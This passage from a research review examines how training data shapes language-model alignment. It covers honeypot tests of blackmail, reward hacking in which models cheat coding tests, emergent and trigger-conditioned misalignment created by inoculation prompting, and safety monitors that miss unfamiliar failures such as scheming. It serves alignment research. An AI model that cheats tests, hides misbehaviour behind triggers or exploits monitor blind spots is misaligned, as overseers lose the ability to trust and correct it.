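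The measurement is also imprecise near zero. If the experiment can't distinguish 1% from 2%, the fair comparison might be with a honeypot set that reaches 2%. A power law through the two known points (3% at 29 million tokens and 1% at 85 million) implies that such a set would need about 43 million tokens, which would halve the gain to about 14.

Better data also takes more work per token. Each advice conversation needed two versions of the prompt and two of the answer, so the 3 million tokens used in training required generating at least 6 million. That is still far less than 85 million, but it doesn't count staff time. Kutasov and colleagues report that they tried many variants of their datasets, and they describe the advice set as the best of the datasets that don't resemble the test. A dataset chosen because it scored best among many on the same honeypots will tend to look somewhat better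 than it is.

The advice was also somewhat related to the test. The researchers began by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action in its own interest, and asking for relevant principles. The developer ran all these experiments on its own models, with its own tests, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other organisations' models may respond differently.

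An older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour, provides stronger evidence for the advice than the ratio does. The advice model had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots. No amount of honeypot data tested matched the advice on this measure, so k is undefined over that range. This result comes closer than any of the honeypot scores to showing a design effect that more data does not erase.

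### The same content as documents and as chat

Another comparison came closer to holding content fixed. The researchers generated several sets of documents about Claude's character. Some described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and others described how Claude tends to behave or what it prefers. Claude wrote a user question for each document, with a lightly rephrased version of the document as the answer. The researchers then trained separate models on the documents and on these question-and-answer chats.

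In tests, training on any kind of document rather than its chat version made the model better at recalling facts about the constitution and less likely to make things up. On open-ended questions about values, the documents worked only slightly better. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that documents work better for facts because the model learned facts from documents throughout pretraining. Chats on an unfamiliar subject may instead teach it that the assistant makes confident claims about things the assistant does not know.

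Because the content was matched, this is a better test of design than the 28-fold comparison, but it mostly measures knowledge. Format mattered least on the open-ended questions, which come closest to measuring a disposition. How such documents affect behaviour, and whether the effect lasts through reinforcement learning, are separate questions. Quantity still mattered with better documents, since the blackmail rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens.

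### Variety in an artificial language

Kutasov and colleagues also stress diverse training data, but their evidence comes largely from reinforcement learning, where adding unused tool definitions helped. They came closest to testing variety in fine-tuning when they left out step 4, which was partly meant to break up repeated patterns in the prompts, but this made no clear difference.

Variety is hard to isolate in real text because more varied examples also tend to differ in length, difficulty and subject. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, avoided this problem with an artificial language. Each training sequence has 50 tokens. Two form a fact, made up of a source token and the target token that always goes with it. A template generates the other 48, which are filler. It sets the probability that each filler token follows another and reserves two positions for the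 fact. There are 100 facts and 10 templates.

This setup controls diversity level and contextual structure separately. The diversity level is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training, so at a level of 0.2 each fact appears in two of the ten templates. The contextual structure determines whether templates differ in their filler probabilities, the positions of the fact, or both. The researchers trained small networks for 30,000 steps at each setting, then tested them on facts in templates where those facts had never appeared. The network saw the first half of a sequence, including the source token, and had to complete it with the right target in the right place and plausible filler around it.

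Every network eventually succeeded on familiar pairings of fact and template, although greater diversity slowed the learning of facts. On new pairings, the harm from low diversity depended on what varied. When only the positions varied, networks trained at diversity levels of 0.1 or 0.2 had no trouble with the filler but learned slowly, or never, where to put the target. When only the filler probabilities varied, networks placed the target correctly, but long training at diversity levels below 0.3 made their filler worse.

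Recall of the facts depended on diversity in a similar way. In some structures, networks trained at very low diversity never learned to recall facts in new templates, however long training continued. With little training, recall was best at an intermediate level of diversity. Networks trained on the most varied data did worse at first but later overtook the rest, so someone running a short experiment could have concluded that too much variety is harmful.

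The low-diversity networks could have generalised better, but training on the narrow data had not produced a network that did. When the researchers transplanted a high-diversity network's input and output layers, which convert tokens to and from the network's internal numbers, the remaining layers learned to generalise even from low-diversity data.

For facts, then, variety can have an effect that more training does not replace. If values work like facts, and situations like templates, a model that sees honesty in only two kinds of situation will not be honest in a third. The honeypot-trained models fit this pattern, since they did well on honeypots and no better elsewhere. But the comparison may not hold, because the artificial language has no choices or conflicting motives, and a disposition may spread in ways that a paired token does not.

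### Variety and unfamiliar failures

A less encouraging result comes from monitors, which are models that read conversations and flag unsafe ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure, including scheming, extreme flattery and lies about failed tool calls. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, a monitor based on Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of familiar unsafe ones. Across the seven new kinds, it caught only about 31% on average, ranging from none of the insecure code to 83% of the attempts to control the user.

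The researchers then asked whether more varied training would close the gap. Several of the seven failures resemble each other, so adding some of them to the training data would not have been a fair test. Instead, for each failure, they compared two setups trained on the other six. In the first, they trained a separate monitor on each of the six and counted a conversation as caught if any monitor flagged it. In the second, they trained one monitor on all six together. Both setups benefit from any resemblance between failures, so an advantage for the single monitor should come from training one model on varied data.

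The single monitor was much better than the separate ones at detecting hidden tool use and scheming, but there was little difference for most of the other failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some new failures, but not reliably. The single monitor was also trained on more data than any of the separate ones, which should have favoured it, so its lack of a consistent advantage is more notable.

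This is only indirect evidence about dispositions. A monitor classifies text that another model wrote, and a model can correctly flag misconduct that it would commit. The monitor was also trained on one label per conversation, safe or unsafe, whereas Anthropic's advice data gave the model a whole response to imitate, including the reasons for it. Variety might help more when the examples contain more to learn from.

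### Does variety make a model safer?

The most direct comparison of variety with quantity is *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and the researchers tested which safety examples best prevent this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. They chose the safety examples at random, evenly across categories of harm, or evenly across those categories but only from examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. A scoring model rated the answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The average was 2.37 with no safety examples.

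| Safety examples | Random | Balanced by category | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The number of examples had by far the larger effect. Going from 50 to 1,000 random examples lowered the score by 1.59, while the better of these two selection methods lowered it by at most 0.29 compared with random examples at the same size. The number of updates can't explain this, since the 20,000 ordinary examples make up nearly all of every training set. Pham and colleagues emphasise the benefit of balancing, but at most sizes the benefit is within the margin of error.

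By interpolation from the table, about 205 random examples would match the 1.19 achieved by 150 balanced refusals, so the data-efficiency ratio k is about 1.4. For balancing alone at that size, k is about 1.2. These savings are modest next to Anthropic's figure.

The difference is partly due to the baseline. The pool already covered many kinds of harm, so a random sample was varied too, and at 1,000 examples every method used two-fifths of the pool. Because the experiment compares two varied datasets, it provides little evidence about narrow ones. None of the methods changed the content of the responses.

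Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, did vary the responses, and more drastically. They paired the same harmful prompts with four sets of safe answers: one fixed refusal, several refusal templates, ordinary safe responses, and safe responses in a range of styles. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on each set, then tried to undo the training with either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

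Models became safer as their training responses became more varied. They also lost their safety more slowly when that training was undone, even when compared at the same level of safety. The pattern held for both models and both ways of undoing the training, with three seeds each.

Huang and colleagues had predicted it from a formula for how fine-tuning changes the probability of a safe response. One part, the driving force, depends on the new training data. The other, the rebound force, depends only on the model's present state. In a simplified form, with s as the probability that the response will be safe,

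rebound = − s Σ pᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ qⱼ².

The pᵢ are the probabilities of the possible next tokens in responses that turn out safe, and the qⱼ are those in responses that turn out unsafe. Σ pᵢ² is 1 if a safe response can begin in only one way and 0.1 if it can begin in ten equally likely ways, so the pull away from safety is ten times weaker in the second case. A model with a single stock refusal is easier to make unsafe again because all its safety depends on a few tokens.

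Huang and colleagues could not measure these forces in a large model, so the experiment shows only that the behaviour is consistent with the formula. A fixed refusal also contains less information than an ordinary answer and is probably shorter, so variety was not the only thing that changed, but the number of prompts does not explain the difference between the models.

This fits other results. In Anthropic's work, rewriting the prompts had no clear effect, while rewriting the responses had a very large one. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples and found that some smaller sets with more varied wording in the responses produced better models than larger, less varied sets, though it measured general performance, not safety. A likely reason is that the loss is usually computed only on the response tokens, so a thousand different prompts with the same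 refusal give the model nearly the same text to imitate a thousand times.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) identifies the same mismatch in large safety datasets, which have varied prompts but refusals that hardly vary. It concludes that more diversity in the data may have limited impact and that developers should change the training objective instead. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that varying the refusals would be a simpler remedy.

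However, varied responses are not always safer. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had either one model or four models of similar size answer about 15,000 harmless prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the answers and tested it with harmful questions combined with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. They were most concerned about high-quality harmful answers, since these are the most usable.

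Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama on answers from a single small model seemed especially risky. For the 70-billion version, the effect of variety depended on the size of the models that wrote the answers. When trained on several sources, it gave dangerous answers more often as the source models got larger, but with a single source it gave them less often when that source was medium-sized rather than small. Schaffelder and Gatt suspect that large models each have their own consistent way of handling risky requests, and that mixing them gives the new model conflicting lessons. They caution that their sources differed in style and safety training as well as in number, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

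If the conflict explanation is right, variety helps when the examples express one set of values in many ways and may hurt when they express several different sets. *STAR-1* (2025) selects 1,000 safety examples for both quality and variety. It keeps those whose reasoning a judge model rates as safe and accurate, then balances them across eight categories and 18 sources. Because the dataset was selected for both, it can't be used to separate the effect of quality from that of variety.

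It is hard to predict what a model will learn from a dataset, even when training targets one value at a time. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) built 49 datasets, each with 4,000 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response followed a particular value from Anthropic's constitution more closely than the other. They trained four models to prefer those responses, one value at a time, and repeated the experiment with supervised fine-tuning. They measured how closely each model followed 66 values in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict.

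For each pair of values, they calculated how much the model's adherence to one changed after training on the other. If adherence rose from a to a′, the effect is (a′ − a)/(1 − a), the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. If it fell, the effect is (a′ − a)/a. Since the preference datasets are all the same size, differences between these effects can't come from the number of examples.

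They then tried to predict the effects before training. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity while it followed or violated each value worked better, with correlations of up to 0.45, although most of the variation remained unexplained. A developer who wants to replace quantity with better content therefore has to identify that content by training a model or examining its internal activity, and can't rely on reading the list of values.

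## Does the context around an example change what the model learns from it?

The same response can teach a model different things depending on the request that comes before it. The cleanest evidence is a control from the original emergent misalignment experiment, where users asked for the insecure code and gave a harmless reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Only the users' messages differed, yet GPT-4o's misalignment rate fell from about 20% to almost zero. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this control with GPT-4.1 and seven seeds, and the rate was again close to zero.

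This comparison holds more constant than comparisons between datasets with different content, because the responses the model learns to predict, the number of examples and the number of updates are all the same. Changing the number of examples can't replace changing the context, because with the original messages, misalignment stays low only when there are too few examples to teach the model much of anything.

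The idea of competing characters offers an explanation. An assistant that slips a security hole into an unsuspecting user's code is probably malicious, but one that writes the same code for a teacher who asked for it is probably just helpful. Each example with the teacher's request therefore adds almost nothing in the log-odds formula, so even 6,000 of them add up to very little.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

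In October 2025 two groups described inoculation prompting, a method based on this effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested it mainly on GPT-4.1, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used smaller open models. Both papers are called *Inoculation Prompting* because the groups, which had been testing the idea separately, agreed on a shared name when they learned of each other's work.

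The method is meant for data that teach something useful and something harmful at once:

1. The developer identifies the harmful behaviour in the training responses.
2. The developer writes an instruction that asks for this behaviour, ideally one that already brings it out in the untrained model.
3. The developer adds the instruction to the training prompts and leaves the responses alone.
4. The model trains on the modified examples in the usual way.
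5. After training, the developer drops the instruction and uses ordinary prompts.

Suppose a training prompt asks for a function that finds the largest number in a list, and includes one test in which the list 3, 9, 4 must give 9. The training response is a function that returns 9 for any list, so it passes the test but is useless. Without inoculation, the model learns to cheat on an ordinary request for code. Inoculation adds a request to the prompt for code that passes this test and fails on other inputs. The response then does what the user asked, so it is less likely to teach the model to cheat when nobody asks.

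Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B only on cheats of this kind. With two of their four inoculation instructions, the model wrote correct solutions more often after training than before. They think it still learned Python syntax and instruction-following from the cheats. They also tested three other unwanted lessons, usually with at least five runs per result. For each lesson, only some of the instructions worked.

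| Training data | Unwanted lesson | Instruction that worked | Instruction that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that cheats on tests | Cheating | Pass only the given test | Avoid the language C# |
| Restaurant reviews | Any review that mentions ambiance is positive | Reviews about ambiance score higher | Reviews about shoe size score higher |
| Maths problems that the user has solved correctly | Agreeing with users who are wrong | Behave as if the solution is correct | Praise the user |
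| Persuasive but insulting Reddit replies | Insulting people | Write a very mean reply | Write a reply that will trigger a moderation system |

The instruction to praise the user weakened only the behaviour it described. After training, the model praised users less but agreed with their mistakes as often as before. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

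Tan and colleagues showed this selectivity with harmless traits. They rewrote answers to maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then trained GPT-4.1 on them. The model then used Spanish and capitals for unrelated requests. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

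They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, using insecure code, examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and answers that express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned to some degree. Training with the same system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced this effect in all three cases. When tested without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code.

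The controls show that the protection depends on the content of the added text. One effective prompt stated that the model writes code, that this code often contains a subtle error, and that the model is otherwise helpful and honest. A placebo version kept nearly all of this wording but replaced the statement about the error with a remark that users often ask for code, and it gave no protection.

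### A formula for the effect

Wichers and colleagues sketch a simple model of why the instruction's content matters. Let T₀ be how often the untrained model shows a trait when it gets an ordinary prompt, T_s how often it shows the trait when it gets the instruction, and T\* how often the training responses show it. They assume that training raises the rate to T\* in the context used for training. The question is how much of that change carries over to ordinary prompts. They call the proportion k, which is unrelated to the data-efficiency ratio:

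k = (change under the ordinary prompt) / (change under the instruction).

After training, the rate under an ordinary prompt is therefore

T₀ + k(T\* − T_s).

Suppose the training responses flatter the user 90% of the time and the untrained model does so 10% of the time. The table shows how often the model flatters the user under an ordinary prompt after training with each of three instructions.

| Instruction during training | Rate it produces before training | Rate after training, k = 1 | Rate after training, k = 0.3 |
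|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 10% | 90% | 34% |
| Weak request for flattery | 50% | 50% | 22% |
| Strong request for flattery | 80% | 20% | 13% |

If k is 1, only the request for flattery helps, because it leaves the model little to learn. If k is 0.3, even an irrelevant instruction seems to work, because the model learns most of the flattery as something to do when that instruction is present, and the instruction is absent during testing.

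A low k also reduces how much of a useful lesson carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the same examples would raise the model's accuracy from 40% to 95%, and the instruction doesn't affect accuracy before training. Under ordinary prompts, the trained model would reach 95% if k is 1, but only 56.5% if k is 0.3.

Irrelevant instructions failed in both papers, which suggests that k was high in those experiments. Wichers and colleagues also measured k directly. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses with two deliberate traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and compared the changes in eight traits with and without the instruction. Across 32 comparisons, k was close to 1, and slightly lower where the changes were large.

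The formula also explains one of their failures. The model still learned to be playful when they inoculated against brevity, but when the data were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already brought out both traits and left little of either to learn.

For the same reason, they choose an instruction by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that brings out the most unwanted behaviour. This was a useful guide in four of the five cases they tested, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. It failed for the Qwen 2 model trained on cheats, which hadn't learned to follow instructions, so none of the inoculation prompts made it cheat.

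A later experiment suggests that k can be much lower than 1. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious advice written in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model's answers to new questions were 99.4% capitals. Inoculation with instructions drawn at random from a set of three that asked for evil lowered this to 54.8%. The instructions didn't mention capitals, so if k were 1, the model should still have used capitals almost all the time. If it used practically none before training, k was about 0.55.

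A single fixed instruction prevented the malice almost completely, but it also blocked the capitals. A lower k would produce this result, and it makes sense that a fixed sentence is easier to use as a cue than one that varies. Grant and colleagues trained the model to predict the prompts as well as the responses, and found that this makes inoculation suppress harmless traits more strongly. This may partly explain why their result differs from that of Wichers and colleagues.

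### What happens during the updates

The usual explanation for inoculation is that the instruction makes the bad responses less surprising, so the error is smaller and puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. When they then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, the prompt "You are Bob" kept Spanish from spreading about as well as a direct instruction to answer in Spanish did. That prompt could work only through what the model had already learned about Bob. The effect was weaker in a similar test with an assistant called Alice who writes in capitals.

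Grant and colleagues measured how surprising malicious training data was to the model under different instructions. The average loss per token was 3.70 without an instruction. An instruction to be evil lowered it to 3.36, while neutral instructions raised it to 3.83.

They also tested whether training pushes the model towards evil. They defined an "evil" direction as the model's average internal activity over evil responses minus its average over responses that were the opposite of evil. They then compared this direction with the change in activity that would reduce the loss on the training data, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average cosine was 0.0122 without an instruction, 0.0145 with a neutral instruction and 0.0023 with an evil one, so inoculation removed most of a push towards evil that was already small.

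A further test showed that inoculation's effect on this push does not account for the protection. Grant and colleagues deleted the part of each update signal that lay along the evil direction, at every layer of the network. Without inoculation, the model became about as evil as before, scoring 89.6 out of 100 with the deletion and 90.0 without it. With inoculation, the scores were 1.1 and 1.2. The lower loss fits the idea that the instruction explains the behaviour away, although nobody has shown that the lower loss causes the protection.

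The same experiments provide some evidence that the instruction also serves as a cue. A cue alone was not enough, since random and neutral instructions left at least 95% of the evil. But instructions to flatter the user left only 66% on average, with scores for individual prompts ranging from 12 to 84 out of 100. Most of the evil that remained in inoculated models disappeared when the researchers tested them with a different system prompt from the one used in training, so some of what the models had learned was evidently tied to the training context.

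### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reinforcement learning, where the model finds the bad behaviour itself. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's training environments also became misaligned in other ways. This wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90% when the instructions during training presented the cheating as acceptable. Anthropic has since begun to use inoculation prompting when training Claude.

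Adding the instruction affected how far the cheating generalised, without requiring a change to the environment's reward rule. The effect depended on when the researchers added it. In the successful version, the model saw the instruction both while producing its attempts and while learning from them. When the researchers instead inserted it into finished attempts and fine-tuned the model on those, misalignment persisted, especially in tests where the model had to carry out tasks with tools.

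*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested inoculation in reinforcement learning with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters. The model was given about 15,400 questions about money, health and extreme sports and rewarded for dangerous advice. Trained without an instruction, it gave harmful answers nearly all the time, including on unrelated tests. Instructions describing the model as a misaligned assistant greatly reduced this on average, but the misalignment still spread in at least one run. Results varied widely between seeds, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

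### Misalignment that waits for a cue

The main objection to all these results is that the tests may be missing the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation, like mixing in harmless conversations, can leave what they call conditional misalignment, which appears only in response to a cue from training.

In their simplest demonstration, the researchers generated 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 ordinary recipes without fish. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes of the two in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions at any of these levels. The researchers then asked the same questions with a reference to fish or the sea.

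With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of requests for ways to make quick money in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip and zero when the user was bored on a road trip. The rates rose with the share of poisonous recipes. These rates are low, but the cue is an ordinary topic and the questions have nothing to do with cooking. The model had linked a general tendency to give misaligned answers to the sea, although the only bad examples in its training data were recipes.

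The harmless-purpose control has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 looked aligned after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. But when Dubiński and colleagues framed the test questions as coming from a teacher preparing a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code had a rate near zero on the same questions, so the framing alone did not cause the misalignment. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

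Inoculated models had less predictable triggers. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described it as truth-seeking or as direct and honest. The rate varied by prompt and reached 31%. These harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1.

One training set mixed 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, without naming him, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on it gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as the 90. Dubiński and colleagues tried to inoculate against this by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In nine of ten runs, the inoculated models almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but they did so nearly every time when the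 instruction was restored. Telling them never to adopt an unexpected character also triggered the behaviour, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

Wichers and colleagues had found less of this. When they gave inoculated models the training instruction again, most were no more likely to misbehave than models trained without it, but in two of six cases they were more likely to. However, they tested requests for the bad behaviour, not harmless prompts that resembled those requests.

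### The inventors' response

The people who developed inoculation prompting largely accept the objection. Tan and colleagues reported in their original paper that telling an inoculated model it writes insecure code could bring back broad misalignment. They suggested that such models may learn to show the trait only when something triggers it. Daniel Tan also co-wrote the conditional misalignment paper. In February 2026, two other members of his original team, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, argued that this conditioning confounds the results of inoculation experiments.

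The three of them then worked on an alternative, described in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). The paper confirms that inoculation prompting creates "surprising backdoors", where harmless prompts can trigger the trait because they share a keyword or structure with the instruction. The adapters create fewer of these backdoors but do not suppress the unsurprising ones. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the instruction more selectively to narrow the range of triggers and preserve desired traits.

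A different response is that fine-tuning on another model's answers is an unfair test of a method that Anthropic uses in reinforcement learning. To address this, Dubiński and colleagues built two datasets of confidently wrong answers to the same 6,000 trivia questions. GPT-4.1 wrote one set and Qwen3-32B wrote the other, both under an instruction to get trivia wrong. They then trained GPT-4.1 on each set with this instruction in the prompt. When they tested it with the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. When they tested it with a harmless or opposite version of the instruction, the model trained on its own wrong answers showed no misalignment.

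So the source of the responses made a difference for GPT-4.1 at a fixed sample count. Changing the source also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B. Training on responses that include the writer's reasoning helped DeepSeek too. Its rate under the exact instruction was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% with the reasoning removed from the same responses. An earlier set written without any reasoning had produced 18.4%. Most of the drop therefore happened without the reasoning in the training text, so training on the reasoning can't be the main cause.

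Dubiński and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's better results come partly from these two features. They also suggest that cheating on a coding task is less strongly associated with malice than insecure code or Nazi views are, which would make it easier to explain away. They did not run reinforcement learning, so this is conjecture.

### A word invented for the purpose

If ordinary words in an instruction become triggers, a developer could instead use a word that nobody will ever type, but a meaningless word can't explain bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tried to solve this by adding a new token to Nemotron's vocabulary and giving it a meaning during midtraining, before the model saw any bad examples. They call this inoculation midtraining.

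The researchers generated about 300 million tokens of documents describing AIs that misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode for the sake of safety research and behave well everywhere else. In a typical document, an AI in this mode tells someone with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. A researcher's note then explains that outside the mode, the AI would have told the person to get emergency care. The researchers midtrained a model on these documents and gave it ordinary assistant training. They then fine-tuned it on about 18,400 examples of risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the new token.

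The model gave harmful answers to 21% of questions like those in training, compared with 49% for a model without the special midtraining. On unrelated tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. The same system prompt without the midtraining did not reduce harmful answers. But ordinary inoculation prompting did better on questions like those in training and about equally well on the unrelated tests, with far less work.

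In a separate series of runs that varied the amount of midtraining data, 10 million tokens did almost nothing, and 300 million worked best, with rates of 26% and 19%. With 1.8 billion tokens, the rates rose again to 38% and 26%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, with enough repetition, the descriptions of misbehaving AIs may influence the model more than the condition attached to them. The best amount for this model did not carry over to others in the same family, where the method failed on the 30-billion-parameter version and had mixed results on the 550-billion one.

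The new token didn't stop the leaks. The researchers told the model in ordinary words, without the token, that it was in quarantine, sandbox or simulation mode. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| System prompt | Questions like those in training | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21 | 17 |
| Sandbox mode | 38 | 27 |
| Simulation mode | 43 | 33 |
| Quarantine mode | 51 | 37 |

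Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts produced rates of 0% and 2%. The words became triggers only when the model learned the bad behaviour. "Quarantine" might be a predictable leak, since the documents explain the token in similar terms, but developers also use words like "sandbox" in ordinary software work.

Another leak appeared in reinforcement learning. When each prompt combined a request for advice with detailed formatting rules, and the reward covered both, the models learned to follow the rules with or without the token. But adding formatting rules to the test questions made the midtrained models more misaligned. Models trained with ordinary inoculation prompting were much less affected. O'Brien and colleagues think the formatting became a cue because the token, unlike the inoculation prompt, allowed the models to link the bad advice to another visible feature of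 the prompt.

### A changed disposition or changed conditions?

A fair test of whether inoculation hid a bad disposition has to compare each prompt's effect on the trained model with its effect on the untrained one, as *Inoculation Adapters* also recommends. In the example with k at 1, the strong request for flattery produced flattery 80% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, while the ordinary prompt produced it 10% and then 20% of the time. The gap between the two prompts was 70 points both before and after training, and it reflects the model's willingness to follow instructions. An inoculated model's misbehavior when someone repeats the instruction therefore does not show that training hid a bad disposition.

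Some of the leaks pass this test. Prompts about honesty did not make the original GPT-4.1 misaligned, and the word "sandbox" did not make Nemotron dangerous before it was fine-tuned on the risky advice. Training created the condition in these cases. Nemotron's fine-tuning raised the rate about 40% as much under the ordinary prompt as under "quarantine".

Context can also affect how much of a behaviour the model learns, not only the conditions that trigger it. GPT-4o trained on insecure code with no harmless purpose gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when the test questions resembled coding tasks. After training on the same code with a harmless purpose, it gave them 0.4% of the time, even when a coding template surrounded the questions. The two sets of test prompts were not identical, but the wording is unlikely to explain so large a difference. If context had changed only the conditions,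 the right cue would have brought back the full effect, so the users' reasons seem to have prevented most of the misalignment from forming in this model. The Hitler persona is the opposite extreme, because inoculation made the behaviour depend on an instruction but left it at nearly full strength when the instruction was present.

One possible reason for the difference is that the users who wanted insecure code gave many different reasons, while the inoculation prompt in the Hitler experiment was always the same sentence. Varied wording gives the model no exact phrase to use as a cue, but it may also weaken the protection. In the experiments by Grant and colleagues, drawing from three instructions left an evil score of 32 out of 100, while using a single instruction left a score close to zero. This suggests that part of the single instruction's apparent success came from the model using it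 as a cue.

Context also seems to affect the traits a model is learning much more than those it already has. Grant and colleagues further trained an already malicious model on malicious data, with and without the three instructions, and the scores differed by only 0.7 points. A fixed instruction did lower a mildly malicious model's score by about 9 points out of 34, but this effect is far smaller than the protection the same method gives a model that has not yet learned the trait.

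## Does the order of the same examples change the result?

An instruction that kept a model from learning malice had almost no effect on a model that was already malicious, so what a model learns from an example can depend on what came before it. A few good examples at the end of training quickly repaired GPT-4o, which also suggests that order matters, but the amounts of good and bad data also differed in that comparison. A strict test of order trains two models on the same examples, the same number of times, and changes only the sequence.

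If the two models then differ, the cause may be recency or path dependence. In a recency effect, the latest examples dominate because nothing has come after them yet, and a little more training on all the examples would remove the effect. In path dependence, early training sends the model in a direction that later training doesn't reverse, so the final model depends on the course of its training as well as the data. A developer can deal with recency by putting the important examples last, but if path dependence is strong, a bad start could be hard to repair.

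### Why gradient descent is sensitive to order

Some ways of learning ignore order entirely. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it after every example. If the learner treats the examples as exchangeable, meaning that it assumes their sequence carries no information, its final beliefs are

P(hypothesis | examples) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(x₁ | hypothesis) × … × P(xₙ | hypothesis).

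A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so shuffling the examples doesn't change it. The same is true of the log-odds formula for choosing between a helpful and a harmful character. Under that formula, a hundred bad examples and a hundred equally strong good ones leave the odds where they started, whichever come first. The formula therefore can't explain why a few examples at the end of training have so much influence.

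Gradient descent differs because each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Let θ be the current parameters and η the step size. Each update moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which at θ is g_A for batch A and g_B for batch B. As in the influence formula, the matrices H_A and H_B describe the curvature of each batch's loss, meaning how its gradient changes as the parameters move.

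A step on A moves the parameters to θ − ηg_A. At this new point the gradient for B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. Taking a step on B from there, and then doing the same in reverse, gives

A then B: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

B then A: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B.

Most of the terms cancel, and the leading difference between the two results is

η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

Since η is usually far below 1, η² is tiny, and swapping two neighbouring batches barely changes the result. Order can have a large effect only if many such differences add up. The difference vanishes if the step on A moves the parameters only in directions where the gradient for B stays constant, and vice versa. Batches that use separate parts of the network can therefore come in either order.

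A model with one parameter, θ, shows the effect of order. Example A has the loss ½(θ − 1)², which pulls θ towards 1, and example B has the loss ½(θ + 1)², which pulls it towards −1. Both curvatures are 1. Starting at 0 with a step size of 0.1, a step on A moves θ to 0.1, and a step on B then moves it to −0.01. The reverse order ends at +0.01. The difference of −0.02 matches the formula, 0.01 × (−1 − 1).

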